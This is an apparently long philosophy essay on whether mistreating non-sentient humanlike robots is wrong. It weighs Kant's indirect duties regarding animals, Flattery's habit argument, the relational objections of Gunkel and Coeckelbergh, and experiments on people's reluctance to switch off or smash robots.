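# Respecting People Through How We Treat Robots: Indirect Duties and the Objections of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh

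## What does it mean to respect people through the way we treat things?

Robot ethics is the branch of applied philosophy about how people should build, use and treat robots. One dispute in the field is whether it is wrong to mistreat a robot that looks or acts like a human being if the robot has no feelings to hurt. Some philosophers argue that it is wrong because it fails to respect human beings, even though we owe the robot nothing. They model their argument on that of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that we have duties about how to treat animals but owe those duties to people. Two philosophers of technology, Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, object that this reasoning leaves out the robot itself and rests on a mistaken view of how anything comes to matter morally.

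Suppose a man owns a humanlike robot with a face and a voice. Alone in his garage, he smashes it with a hammer while it raises its arms and begs him to stop. He continues until it is quiet, then disposes of the pieces, and nobody ever learns what he did. Suppose too that the robot felt nothing. It pleaded because its makers programmed it to do so when its sensors registered a blow.

Many people will feel that something is wrong here, and real cases provoke similar feelings. In 2015 Boston Dynamics published a video in which an employee kicks its robot dog, Spot, which staggers sideways and scrambles to regain its balance. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, recalls that many viewers expressed discomfort or anger, although no one doubted that Spot was incapable of suffering. It is harder to say what would be wrong in the garage case.

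When someone smashes a thing, the usual complaint is that it belonged to somebody else, but this man owned the robot. Flattery illustrates the point with cars. The law forbids people to smash a neighbour's car windows but lets them smash their own. A rule that protected humanlike robots for the sake of people would also have to cover a person's own robots, for a reason unrelated to lost property. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reports that the philosopher Vincent Müller thinks we may wrong a robot's owner by mistreating the robot, but can no more wrong the robot than we can wrong a pencil or a toaster. On Müller's account, the man with the hammer in the garage wrongs nobody, because he is the robot's owner.

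Laws against animal cruelty apply even in a person's own garage, so a man may not beat his own dog. But as Flattery grants, those laws usually rest on the view that animals are sentient, meaning that they can consciously experience pleasure and pain. By assumption, the garage robot is no more sentient than a car with a howling alarm, even if the robot's howls are more convincing. This assumption is plausible for present robots, since according to Nyholm, most writers on the question doubt that any current robot is sentient. If the robot could suffer, its suffering would explain why mistreating it is wrong, without any appeal to other people.

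The secrecy also rules out some consequences, since no child sees the violence and no video of it circulates. Mamak, a writer whom Flattery cites, worries about violence against robots in public and the discomfort it causes, and says outright that the law should not ban private violence against them. But secrecy does not rule out every consequence, because what the man does in the garage may change him.

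The feeling may also be an error, like flinching at a waxwork. In *Is It Wrong to Kick a Robot?*, Coeckelbergh admits that such cases seem puzzling at first sight, because the robots' makers designed them as machines, and he keeps the word "abuse" in quotation marks. Whether the feeling is mistaken depends on what we can owe to whom, and philosophers have a few terms for this.

### Status and duties

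A being has moral status when we must take it into account for its own sake. Dogs are the usual example. Someone thinking of leaving a dog in a hot car has to consider what will happen to the dog, whatever its owner would say. A car has no moral status, so although we have good reasons not to damage a neighbour's car, they all come from what we owe the neighbour.

A direct duty is one we owe to the being we are treating well or badly. If dogs have moral status, we owe it to a dog not to kick it. An indirect duty concerns how we treat something, but we owe it to another being or to ourselves. For example, we owe it to our neighbour not to scratch their car.

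Indirect duties need not depend on property rights, although the car example may suggest that they do. A corpse feels nothing, and most people think nobody owns it in the way that one owns a car. Yet a mortuary attendant who uses a dead man's chest as an ashtray seems to wrong somebody, perhaps the dead man or his family. Similarly, a woman who buys a flag and spits on it has damaged only her own cloth. If she has done wrong, she has wronged the people the flag stands for, and she could not have wronged them in that way by spitting on a tea towel. People who disagree about whether spitting on a flag is wrong disagree about what the act means and who may take it personally, not about the damage to the cloth.

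If the dead man in the mortuary had no family and nobody ever found out what the attendant did, the total harm would be close to zero. A deontological argument is based on what we owe to someone rather than on the total good or harm that results. Here it would start from the claim that we owed the dead man better. Someone who thinks the man in the garage did wrong, but does not want to rest the case on what he might do next, needs an argument of this kind.

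The garage case is harder than the mortuary case in one way, because the robot was never a person. The corpse was once a particular person, who is an obvious candidate for the one we owe restraint to. Anyone making a deontological argument about the garage case therefore has to identify the people the man failed to respect, and explain how he could have failed to respect them through an act that touched none of them.

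### Which robots, and what gives anything moral status

The dispute is about social robots, which are designed to interact with people as a companion or partner would. Nyholm's examples include Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch in a way some people find soothing. A Roomba vacuum cleaner is also a robot, since it senses the furniture and steers round it, but it doesn't look like a companion. Some social robots are also humanoid, which means they look and behave like human beings. Pepper does so in a stylised way, while Erica imitates a woman very closely. The best-known humanoid is probably Hanson Robotics' Sophia, which has appeared on American television and became a citizen of Saudi Arabia in 2017. Nyholm notes that critics say the company greatly exaggerates how advanced Sophia's artificial intelligence is.

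Flattery does not say exactly how humanlike a robot must be before this question arises, and relies on examples instead. He includes robots that resemble sentient animals as well as humanoids. He leaves out some other things that people have treated as alive, such as Roombas and the pet rocks of the 1970s. He is interested in people's involuntary reaction to a machine that looks and acts as if it were in pain, whereas treating a rock as a pet is a choice.

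A dog has moral status and a car does not. The most common explanation, which Flattery calls the properties view, is that a being has moral status because of what it is in itself. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about which properties count, but the standard candidates are consciousness (sentience in particular), self-consciousness and intelligence. On this view, a stray dog that no human has ever met has moral status because it can suffer, just as a family pet does. Moral status is then objective, like having a spine. Custom and law can recognise or ignore it but cannot create it, so Sophia's Saudi citizenship is no evidence either way about whether Sophia has it.

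### Three positions on robots

Some people think that robots have moral status or will one day have it. Darling (2015), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, describes a familiar picture, sometimes illustrated with *Blade Runner*, in which technology advances until robots deserve consideration because they are "just like us". As Flattery sets out the reasoning, sentient beings have moral status and we have a reason to protect whatever has moral status, so we would have a reason to protect robots if they became sentient. In Nyholm's account, the philosopher John Danaher holds that we should give moral consideration to a robot that consistently behaves like beings with moral status, whether or not we can establish that it has an inner life. On Danaher's view, the garage robot's pleading could count in its favour if the rest of its behaviour matched. For those who require actual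 sentience, the robot has no claim to moral consideration, because the case stipulates that it feels nothing.

Others think that robots have no moral status and that we may therefore treat them as we like. This is close to the common reaction. In *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, a review of Gunkel's book, Devlin (2019) says that people often respond to the whole topic with "How absurd!" But doubts about robot sentience show at most that we owe nothing *to* robots. The conclusion that we may treat them as we like also requires that only a thing's own moral status can limit how we treat it, and that general claim is false, as the neighbour's car shows. A defender can reply more narrowly that the car has an owner and the corpse had a life, whereas no such person is connected with the robot in the garage. This is a good reply, and anyone who thinks there is such a person has the burden of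 showing it.

Defenders of the remaining position agree that robots have no moral status, or grant it for the sake of argument, but hold that respect for people still limits how we treat some robots. Flattery observes that someone can hold this position while being thoroughly pessimistic about robot consciousness, and still agree with the optimists that at least some robots should be protected. He lists nearly twenty authors and teams who have defended it to some extent, of whom Darling is the best known. The protection need not be legal. Flattery uses "rights" broadly, for anything from a statute to a social norm that people enforce, and someone could think that the man did wrong without wanting the police involved.

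The arguments about respect are meant to establish indirect duties, and two of them link robots to people in different ways. According to the habit argument, mistreating humanlike or animal-like robots makes us more likely to mistreat people. According to the expressive argument, mistreating a humanlike robot shows disrespect for the people it resembles, whatever the effects.

### What Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object to

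Gunkel and Coeckelbergh both criticise indirect arguments, but neither wants to deny robots all consideration. Gunkel's *Robot Rights* (2018) is a philosophical case for the rights of robots. In *2020*, an article for the MIT Press, Gunkel (2020) welcomed the prospect that the idea would get the public attention he thinks it deserves. Flattery, citing an article from 2021, lists Coeckelbergh among those who have defended the indirect argument to some extent.

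Coeckelbergh and Gunkel both question the usual way of deciding whether something has moral standing (here a synonym for moral status). In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) seeks critical distance from what he calls the "standard" approach, which bases moral standing on properties. In *Robot rights*, Gunkel criticizes a public debate between the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Tim Crane about the moral standing of AI for resting entirely on a hidden and flawed assumption that a thing's intrinsic properties, such as consciousness or suffering, determine its moral worth. People can make this assumption whether they expect robots to become sentient or think they never will.

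The defender of an indirect argument can too, though they may seem to reconcile the two. Flattery, who defends the habit argument, says it is best understood as assuming the properties view. The argument starts from the premise that the robot has no moral status because it lacks the relevant property, and only then addresses what we owe to people. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think this starting point is already mistaken. They favour a relational view, on which moral status arises from how beings relate and respond to one another.

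None of this commits them to a quick verdict in the robot's favour. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) asks for "less certainty and more caution and patience" in thinking about moral standing. But the relational view does change what follows from the stipulation in the garage case that the robot feels nothing. If sentience is the property that counts, then on the properties view the man owed the robot nothing, whereas on the relational view we would still have to ask how he had lived with it.

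## What did Kant say about duties concerning animals and things?

Kant would have called both dogs and robots things. He wrote little about how we should treat animals or inanimate objects. The main texts are a passage in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), some lectures that survive in students' notes, and about two pages of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In them Kant gives more than one reason for not mistreating animals, and some of these reasons apply to robots more easily than others.

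### Persons and things

In the *Groundwork*, Kant divides beings into persons and things. Rational beings are persons, and each is an end in itself. Beings without reason are things, which have only a relative worth as means to somebody's ends. Things have a price, so we can replace one with an equivalent, but persons have dignity, which has no equivalent. So, according to the formula of humanity, we must always treat humanity, our own or anyone else's, as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because we may still use people as means. For example, a passenger may use a bus driver as a means of getting to work, as long as the passenger doesn't treat the driver as nothing more than that.

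Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, follows the Kant scholar Thomas Hill in taking "humanity" here to mean rational nature, which angels or rational aliens would also have, rather than the human species. Koukouzelis, in *Autonomy and Duties regarding Non-Human Nature*, more specifically ties dignity to autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law and act out of respect for it. A human face does not give a robot this capacity, and skill at chess probably doesn't either.

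Kant granted that animals have sensation and choice, but he did not count them as persons because he thought they lacked a free rational will. In his scheme, the dog and the robot are both things. The dog's ability to suffer, which most modern readers would see as the obvious difference between them, does not affect its moral status. Broadie and Pybus (1974), in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, draw the harsh consequence that if only persons are ends in themselves, we may use any other being merely as a means. Any limit on what the man may do to his robot must therefore come from what he owes to persons, including himself, since the formula also covers his own humanity.

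### The old dog

In the lectures, Kant imagines a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep. According to Kant, the man breaches no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge, but he does damage something in himself. In a longer extract, reproduced in *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), Kant calls a dog's long and faithful service "an analogue of merit". The dog cannot deserve a reward as a human servant can, but its service is enough like the servant's that the master must reward the dog and look after it in old age. In doing so, he cultivates his duty to humanity.

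Flattery appears to quote the example from Louis Infield's older translation, although he gives the date of Peter Heath's, 1997. In the version he quotes, the man "damages in himself that humanity" he ought to show to others. A reader of the *Groundwork* might conclude that the man has injured his own rational nature and so breached the formula of humanity. Heath's translation has "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which suggests that Kant was talking about humaneness.

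The translations also differ on how cruelty to animals relates to the treatment of people. In the older one, a man who is cruel to animals *becomes* hard in his dealings with people, which is a prediction. In Heath's, he "is also no less hardened towards men", which sounds more like a description of what he is already like. Defenders of the habit argument need the prediction, because if cruelty only reveals existing hardness, stopping the cruelty would not make anybody safer. Neither wording is strong evidence, though, since both are translations of students' notes.

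Kant also discussed lifeless objects in these lectures. Guyer (2012), in *Duties regarding nature*, quotes him reporting that the philosopher Alexander Baumgarten believed in duties towards such objects. Kant commented that these too are indirectly duties towards mankind, because we ought not to destroy what can still be used. This objection is about waste, so it hardly applies to the garage case. The robot would plead just as hard if it were worn out and due for scrap the next morning, but smashing it then would waste nothing.

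### Duties to a being and duties regarding it

The *Metaphysics of Morals* is better evidence, because Kant published it himself. In it, he holds that having a duty to someone means being morally constrained by that being's will. Koukouzelis draws out two conditions. The being must be a person, with a free will subject to the moral law, and we must be able to meet it in experience. A dog fails the first condition, and God fails the second.

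People nevertheless feel that they have duties to animals. Kant thinks this feeling involves an "amphiboly", a confusion between two concepts, in which we mistake an indirect duty, or duty *regarding* a being, for a duty *to* it. In his view, people are right to think that they must not torture a dog, and their only mistake is to think that they owe this to the dog rather than to themselves.

Kant applies this first to the wanton destruction of beautiful things in inanimate nature, such as crystals and plants. It weakens a person's disposition to love something without any thought of using it. That disposition is not itself moral, but it prepares the way for morality. Cruelty to animals is "far more intimately opposed" to a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his shared feeling of their suffering and gradually uproots a disposition that is very useful in his relations with other people.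 Kant allows us to kill animals quickly and painlessly, and to work them within their strength. He abhors agonising experiments done for mere speculation when researchers could reach the same end without them.

In these texts, Kant gives two grounds for not being cruel to animals, and he does not separate them. One is that cruelty to animals hardens us towards people, and the other is that it violates a duty to oneself. Suppose a castaway is alone on an island with a dog and knows that no ship will ever come. Tormenting the dog may well make him a harder man. Even though he has no other people to mistreat as a result, he could still be violating a duty to himself.

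Many readers have attributed only the hardening claim to Kant. Koukouzelis calls this the "psychological interpretation" and objects that it turns the prohibition into mere advice. On this interpretation, someone who is unmoved by suffering but still does right by other people would have no reason to spare animals. Svoboda, in *Duties Regarding Nature*, also rejects the view that cruelty is wrong solely because of its effects on how we treat people. The texts support both of them on this point. Besides the published remark about duty to oneself, Koukouzelis quotes lectures in which Kant, without mentioning any later harm to people, says that a master who turns out his worn-out dog shows "a very small mind" and that tormenting animals is "demeaning to ourselves".

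The duty to oneself still has something to do with effects. When Kant explains in 1797 why cruelty violates it, he says that cruelty dulls a feeling, which is an effect, even if it occurs inside the cruel person. Koukouzelis reports a worry about this from the philosopher Allen Wood. Suppose that, by some quirk of human psychology, abusing animals rid people of violent impulses and left them gentler. If the duty depended on the effect, they would then have a moral reason to abuse animals. Koukouzelis replies that such a quirk is incompatible with the connection Kant draws between nature and moral education, but this seems to restate the connection Wood was questioning.

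A better answer is that treating animals decently may be part of being morally good, not just a means of becoming so. Cruelty would then be a failure of compassion even if it didn't make the person less compassionate afterwards. This goes further than Kant's published explanation, though it fits what he told his students about demeaning ourselves.

### Is the duty perfect or imperfect?

A perfect duty, such as the duty not to lie, requires or forbids specific acts. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to develop one's talents, requires a person to adopt an aim but leaves some latitude about how and when to pursue it. If the duty not to be cruel is imperfect, someone who has tormented an animal once might argue that he has done enough to fulfill the duty because he is kind on most days.

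Flattery says in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the duty is imperfect for Kant, but adds that the distinction does not matter for his purposes. Koukouzelis agrees that the duty is imperfect, and identifies it with the duty to increase one's own moral perfection, which Kant classes as imperfect. He argues that a person could fulfil every perfect duty to himself, by avoiding suicide, drunkenness, lying, avarice and servility, develop his talents too, and still violate his duties regarding nature. But this argument assumes that the list of perfect duties is complete without a duty to refrain from cruelty, which is the point in dispute.

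Kant placed the passage at the end of his discussion of perfect duties to oneself, just before the imperfect ones. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) reads it in that context and makes perfect duties to oneself central to Kant's argument about animals. The placement is not decisive, since Kant calls these pages an "episodic section", or interlude. His wording is stronger evidence that the duty is a perfect one. He says that a person has "a duty to refrain" from cruel treatment, and perfect duties usually require refraining from a definite kind of act. Koukouzelis himself distinguishes between not taking a chance to be kind to an animal and harming it unnecessarily, and says that Kant's examples of unnecessary harm "are to be forbidden".

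The best reading is that the duty not to be cruel is perfect, while the duty to cultivate compassion, for instance by being kind to animals, is imperfect. But the reason Kant gives against cruelty does not fit a strict prohibition well. If cruelty is wrong because it *gradually* uproots a useful feeling, a single act will do little to uproot it. Flattery's reconstruction of the animal argument has the same limitation, since his premise is about people who *regularly* treat animals badly. To condemn a single act, a Kantian does better to argue that the act is demeaning in itself.

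### From the dog to the robot

The hardening claim about animals has two steps. Cruelty dulls our shared feeling of their suffering, and we need that feeling in our dealings with people. The first step, as Kant wrote it, fails for the robot. The robot does not suffer, so the man has no suffering to share, and he knows this. To repair the argument, its defender has to add that our sympathy responds to the look and sound of suffering even when we believe nobody is suffering, and that overriding this response weakens the sympathy we need for people. Kant made neither claim. Both are claims about human psychology that evidence could bear on.

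Kant's remarks about analogy are not much help here. In the lecture, animals' acts are analogues of human acts if they arise from the same principle as ours. A dog that waits at the door for its master is plausibly moved by something like what moves a person who waits. The garage robot, by contrast, pleads because a sensor has registered a blow. Koukouzelis points to a looser notion in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where an analogy is a perfect similarity of relations between two quite different things. In that sense, a robot that has looked after an old man for ten years might stand to him as a faithful servant would. But so might a tractor that has served him for years, and few people think that he demeans himself by selling it for parts. A defender who wants to protect the robot but not the tractor has to explain why the robot's resemblance to a living servant matters when its behavior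 doesn't arise from the same principle.

The last section left open whom the man in the garage failed to respect, and Kant's texts suggest that it was himself. If cruelty violates a duty to oneself, it makes no difference that he acted in secret. But what he does to the robot must count as cruelty, or at least as contempt for his own compassion, and whether it does seems to depend on his state of mind. Suppose he feels pity when the robot raises its arms, and enjoys suppressing that pity and crushing the robot. Then he is treating a morally important part of himself badly, and it is not obvious that the robot's lack of feeling excuses him. But suppose he is a technician who tests how robots break, and the pleading affects him no more than a smoke alarm would. He has overridden no pity and enjoyed nobody's apparent pain. To show that he too violates a duty to himself, we would need the premise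 that acts of this type demean whoever does them, whatever their state of mind, and Kant gives no argument for that premise in the case of artefacts.

Kant's remark about crystals and plants concerns beauty in nature, so it is harder to apply to robots than it might seem, even though crystals and plants feel nothing either. In the *Critique of Judgment* he describes someone who, alone, contemplates a wild flower, a bird or an insect, and would not want nature to be without it even if it did him some harm. This direct interest in natural beauty is always "a mark of a good soul". Kant adds that if someone had fooled this nature lover with artificial flowers and carved birds, his interest would vanish as soon as he found out. A robot seal is much closer to the carved bird than to the real one, so the defender would need to show that we can love artefacts in the same disinterested way. Even then,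 the argument would cover a fine vase as well as a beautiful robot, but not an ugly robot that begged.

Kant ranks cruelty to animals as worse than the destruction of crystals. Sebo says that on Kant's view, beheading a kitten is no worse than beheading a teddy bear, since each act is wrong only because it harms a person who cares about the kitten or the bear. He grants that Kant has a further reason to object in the kitten's case, because cruelty might make us violent towards people. A humanlike robot reacts more like the kitten, though it has no more feeling than the teddy bear. Kant never had to say whether the reaction or the feeling mattered, because every animal he discussed had both.

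### Korsgaard and Sebo on duties to animals

Some Kantians think that Kant drew the wrong conclusion from his own theory. The best known is Christine Korsgaard, who argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that we have duties to animals themselves. She distinguishes two senses in which a being can be an end in itself. In the first, it can make moral laws and be bound by them, which only rational beings can do. In the second, it has a good of its own, even if it can make no laws. The laws rational beings make also protect things like food, rest and freedom from pain, which matter to them because they are creatures for whom life can go well or badly. Animals are such creatures too, so she argues that we cannot consistently insist that our own good matters and deny that theirs does.

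Sebo reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the usual reading of Kant has absurd results for human beings. If rational nature alone is an end in itself, he says, our direct duties protect only people's reasoning and whatever it depends on. We would then have a direct duty not to anaesthetise patients before surgery, because anaesthesia suspends their reason, but only an indirect duty not to amputate their limbs against their will, because they can reason without them. A Kantian might answer that a limb deserves protection because it is attached to a rational being. Sebo thinks this is like giving a dog moral status because it lives in a building that also houses a human.

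Sebo then appeals to another of Kant's formulas, that we should act only on principles we could will as universal laws. Assault fails this test, and Kant regards the two formulas as basically the same, so there must be a direct duty not to assault people. Sebo concludes that this duty protects an end that comes from inclination, the desire not to be abused. He thinks we discover through reason that this end deserves respect, but that reason isn't what we are respecting. Since animals also want not to be abused, he says, we owe them the same duty directly.

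The amputation example is less damaging to the usual reading than Sebo claims. A surgeon who removes a man's arm against his will overrides the man's decision about his own body, which seems as clear a case as any of treating a rational being merely as a means. Sebo allows that acts which insult reason, such as lying, violate a direct duty, and a Kantian can say that the surgeon insults the patient's reason at least as badly as a liar would. But this reply works only for people who can make decisions. It does little to defend that reading for infants or people with severe mental disabilities, who Sebo argues have value because they are sentient and can feel pain, pleasure and happiness.

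A machine that feels nothing gains no status from either revision. Korsgaard's argument needs a being to whom things matter. A lack of oil is not bad *for the engine* in the way that hunger is bad for a dog, because nothing matters to the engine. Sebo limits direct duties to creatures that have inclinations and are capable of pleasure, pain and happiness, so a robot does not qualify just because engineers gave it the goal of avoiding damage, even though a goal is an end of a sort. He also imagines injecting a rock with a "rationality serum" that fails to work, and says that the rock would surely have no moral status. Because he still treats rational nature as sufficient for status, a machine could in principle qualify by being rational without feeling anything, but nothing in the garage case suggests that the robot is rational in Kant's demanding sense.

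The revisions also distinguish dogs from robots. On Kant's view both are things, so anyone who accepts his duties regarding dogs can ask why robots should be different. If Korsgaard or Sebo is right, the main reason not to torment a dog is that we owe it to the dog, and that reason doesn't apply to robots. We could still have indirect duties regarding robots, but a defender of them could no longer argue that everybody already accepts the same kind of duty regarding dogs.

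### Respect before dignity

In *On Respect for Robots* (*Robonomics*, 2023), Tigard amends Kant at a different point. On the usual interpretation, we must respect human beings because they have dignity, a special kind of value. A robot without dignity would then have no claim to respect. Tigard draws on a revisionist interpretation by the Kant scholar Oliver Sensen, in which respect does not depend on dignity. Sensen's *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity* (2009) describes the dignity of humanity as a prerogative that human beings have over the rest of nature because they are free. Tigard argues that, on this interpretation, there might be good reasons to maintain respectful relations with some robots and AI systems.

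If Sensen's interpretation is right, the garage robot's lack of dignity is not enough reason to refuse it respect, because the requirement to respect human beings does not come from their dignity either. In Kant it comes from the moral law, which requires us to respect persons. Human beings still stand above the rest of nature on his interpretation because they are free, and the robot is not free in that sense. Someone who thinks we should respect the robot still has to give a reason.

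## Does cruelty to robots make people worse to one another?

The most common argument for treating robots decently, the habit argument, depends on the psychological claim that mistreating robots makes people more likely to mistreat each other. Most of the evidence people cite concerns how we feel about robots, which is easier to measure than how we later treat each other.

### Anderson, Darling and Flattery

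The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson gave a version of the argument in 2011. Flattery quotes her conclusion that our ethical laws must require respectful treatment even of things without moral standing if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse towards one another. She thought the argument was stronger the more a machine resembled a human in looks or function.

Darling made the argument more briefly in 2012, in a passage that Coeckelbergh quotes, and again in 2016. She wrote that if we treat animals inhumanely, "we become inhumane persons", and she thought the same reasoning extended to robotic companions. But in the same sentence she wrote that what we do to non-humans *reflects* our morality. The two translations of Kant's lecture on the old dog differed in the same way, and here too the habit argument needs the claim that we become worse.

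Flattery sets the argument out more carefully, in two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become more likely to treat human beings badly.
2. We ought not to do things that make us more likely to treat human beings badly.
3. So we ought not to treat sentient-like robots badly.

A sentient-like robot looks and behaves as if it could feel. Treating it badly means doing something to it that would be wrong if it had moral status. Flattery intends the premise about people's behaviour, which we can call the carry-over premise, to be true of most people, so one person who regularly smashes robots but is gentle with people would not refute it.

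As in Flattery's version of the animal argument, the premise is about people who *regularly* do these things, but the conclusion omits "regularly". Strictly, the premises support only a duty not to do them regularly. A defender can answer that single acts make up a habit, but then the wrong in any one act is small, like the harm from a single cigarette.

### Is this consequentialism under another name?

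Flattery assumes without argument that we have a duty not to make ourselves more likely to wrong people, though other considerations can outweigh it. This premise is plausible. Suppose a father knows that he hits his children when he is drunk. He owes it to them not to hit them, and it would be odd if he owed them nothing about the drinking. If he gets drunk before they come home from school and by luck stays calm, he has still put them at risk. The duty not to become more likely to wrong people therefore extends the duty not to wrong them, and is owed to the same people. If the carry-over premise is true, the man with the hammer fails in a duty to his wife, his colleagues and anyone else who deals with him.

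Coeckelbergh calls reasoning of this sort "consequentialist", but in its simple form the charge fails. Under the argument, we do judge an act by what it leads to, but consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong because of the total good or harm that results. Suppose the man films himself smashing the robot, and the film so appals a thousand strangers that they become gentler with their families, while he becomes rougher with his wife. If enough strangers change, a consequentialist should be glad that he did it. Someone who accepts Flattery's premise as a duty can still say that he ought not to have done it, because he owes his wife restraint and improving the home lives of strangers doesn't make up for failing her.

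Part of the objection still holds, though. Whether the man has any such duty regarding robots depends entirely on how smashing them affects him. The philosopher Paula Sweeney, one of the argument's main critics, thinks damaging robots could conceivably give people a safe outlet for aggression. If it did, Wood's worry about cruelty to animals would apply to robots as well, and some people might have a reason to smash them. The habit argument is deontological in its account of whom we owe the duty to, but whether the duty covers robots is an empirical question. And when the subject is legislation, as it often is for Flattery, the reasoning comes close to consequentialism, since a legislator has to compare the risk to the public with the drawbacks of a ban.

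Coeckelbergh suggests an argument that doesn't depend on evidence about whether people who abuse robots go on to treat other people worse. He thinks the strongest ethical argument against mistreating robots comes from virtue ethics, the approach to morality that starts from good and bad character. On this view, repeatedly abusing robots has bad consequences "in any case" for a person's character, whether or not it leads them to treat people worse.

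This may not avoid the problem. If having a bad character includes being disposed to treat people badly, then the claim that abusing robots spoils one's character needs the same evidence as before. If it doesn't, the virtue ethicist has to say what makes the character bad. Perhaps it is enjoying the look of pain. But then the argument, like Kant's duty to oneself, applies to the man who enjoys the robot's pleading but not to the technician who is unmoved by it.

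### Robots cannot suffer, and we know it

David Levy, who writes about relationships between people and robots, objects to the comparison with animals because animals can suffer and robots cannot. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio make the same objection. Flattery replies that the Kantian argument rests only on what cruelty does to us, not on the animal's suffering. Someone who kicks stray dogs despite their yelps may wear down his own aversion to causing pain, and kicking a yelping robot dog could do the same.

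This is a fair answer to Levy, but he also had a related worry. He thought that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might come to accept the same treatment of human beings. That could happen even if hitting the robot didn't affect the parents' own sympathy, but only when someone else is watching, and no one was watching the man in the garage.

Sweeney's objection is harder to meet. She points out that we believe a dog yelps because it is in pain, but that a robot yelps for some other reason. Perhaps, then, a person who smashes robots is only getting used to smashing things that feel nothing. A medical student may cut into a plastic training arm every week without becoming careless with patients' arms. Sweeney compares our feelings for robots with our feelings for fictional characters. People can leave a cinema in tears and be laughing about it a few minutes later, because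 they know nobody died.

Flattery repairs Kant's argument by replying that our moral reactions respond to how a thing looks and behaves, whatever we believe about it, and that they weaken if we keep suppressing them. He adds that we rely on these reactions with people because we don't have time to deliberate about every encounter.

This reply requires that people react morally to robots they know to be unfeeling, that suppressing this reaction weakens it, and that the same reaction guides how they treat people. Nearly all the evidence Flattery cites concerns the first claim. But someone who keeps overriding a reaction may be learning when to ignore it, without the reaction weakening elsewhere. Surgeons learn to override the recoil most people feel at cutting into a living body, and they do not seem more violent than other people outside work. If people who smash robots learn in the same way,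 they could become unmoved by robots and still be moved by people as easily as before.

### How people react to robots

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, ran an experiment close to the garage case, with a dial instead of a hammer. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, alongside the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a moving face, which an experimenter controlled from another room. Depending on the participant, the robot gave good or bad advice and was polite or pushy about it. All the participants knew that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When they were told over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed down as they turned the dial.

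The researchers timed how long people took to finish turning the dial after hearing the instruction. People who had played with the clever, polite robot took 34.5 seconds on average, and people who had played with the stupid, pushy one took 11.8. The averages were 15.3 seconds for the clever, pushy robot and 17.7 for the stupid, polite one. Every participant switched the robot off, though nobody pressed them to.

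For this small experiment, the researchers recruited 49 people, most of them connected with the technical university in Eindhoven, but had to exclude eleven because of a software fault and other irregularities. That left only eight people in each group that met a clever robot, and the researchers ask for "great care" in reading the results. They take the hesitation as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive. Flattery, like earlier critics, denies that such reactions show any such belief. Someone might wait half a minute because it feels rude to interrupt, or because she wants to hear what the robot will say next.

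In an earlier experiment, reported in *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), students hit robots with a hammer. Each of the 25 students got a torch and a Crawling Microbug, a cheap little robot that moves towards light. After three minutes of play, a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter gave the student the hammer and told them to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes. Some robots followed the light well, while others wandered because the researchers had turned down one of their sensors. On average, students hit the "smart" robots 3.4 times and the "stupid" ones 9.6 times.

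Several students were unhappy about it. One said that the robot was innocent, and another called the exercise inhumane. Nearly all of them giggled or laughed, which reminded the researchers of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people laughed nervously while giving what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. But the students damaged all 25 robots. The researchers admit that the number of blows is difficult to interpret, because a student who felt sorry for the robot might have finished it off with one hard blow, and the smart robot may have seemed more expensive. The level of destruction did not differ reliably between the two kinds of robot. The researchers also lost the sound recording they had planned to use to measure hesitation, because of a camera fault, and they call their results more an indication than a proof.

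How human a robot looks seems to affect how much people empathise with it. Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008), in *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, found that people who saw humans mistreat robots empathised more with the human-looking robots than with the mechanical-looking ones. In the web-based experiment that Riek's team reported in 2009, 120 people responded to four robots, and their general level of empathy did not predict how much empathy they expressed for the robots. This is a problem for the habit argument, because if the same disposition were at work with robots and with people, we would expect someone who has a lot of it to show it with both.

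Darling's own results conflict with Riek's on whether kind people are kinder to robots. She and her colleagues asked people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a toy insect that scuttles about, and then to strike it. Coeckelbergh reports that participants hesitated significantly longer if they had first heard the toy's name or a story about its life. Darling's team also measured how much concern participants usually feel for others, and those who scored high were slower to strike, especially when the toy had a story. Some of the difference in results may be due to method, since Riek's team asked people how they felt, while Darling's timed what they did.

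The Hexbug looks nothing like a human being, so a story can apparently do much to make up for a lack of resemblance. A physical body also helps. Seo and colleagues (2015) found that people empathised more with a robot that seemed afraid of losing its memory when it was in the room than when it was simulated. Suzuki and colleagues (2015), whom Coeckelbergh cites, recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife about to cut a finger. The researchers interpreted the responses to both as empathy, though the response to human hands was stronger.

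Darling's best-known demonstration was a workshop without experimental controls. Groups of people played with Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs, for about 45 minutes, and after a break Darling told them to hurt the robots and then to destroy them. Flattery reports that every participant refused to destroy a Pleo, while Coeckelbergh reports that most of them hesitated. In either case, they were sitting among people who had just watched them play with the dinosaur, and few people would want to be the first to take a hatchet to it in front of that group. It would be more informative to know what each participant would have done alone.

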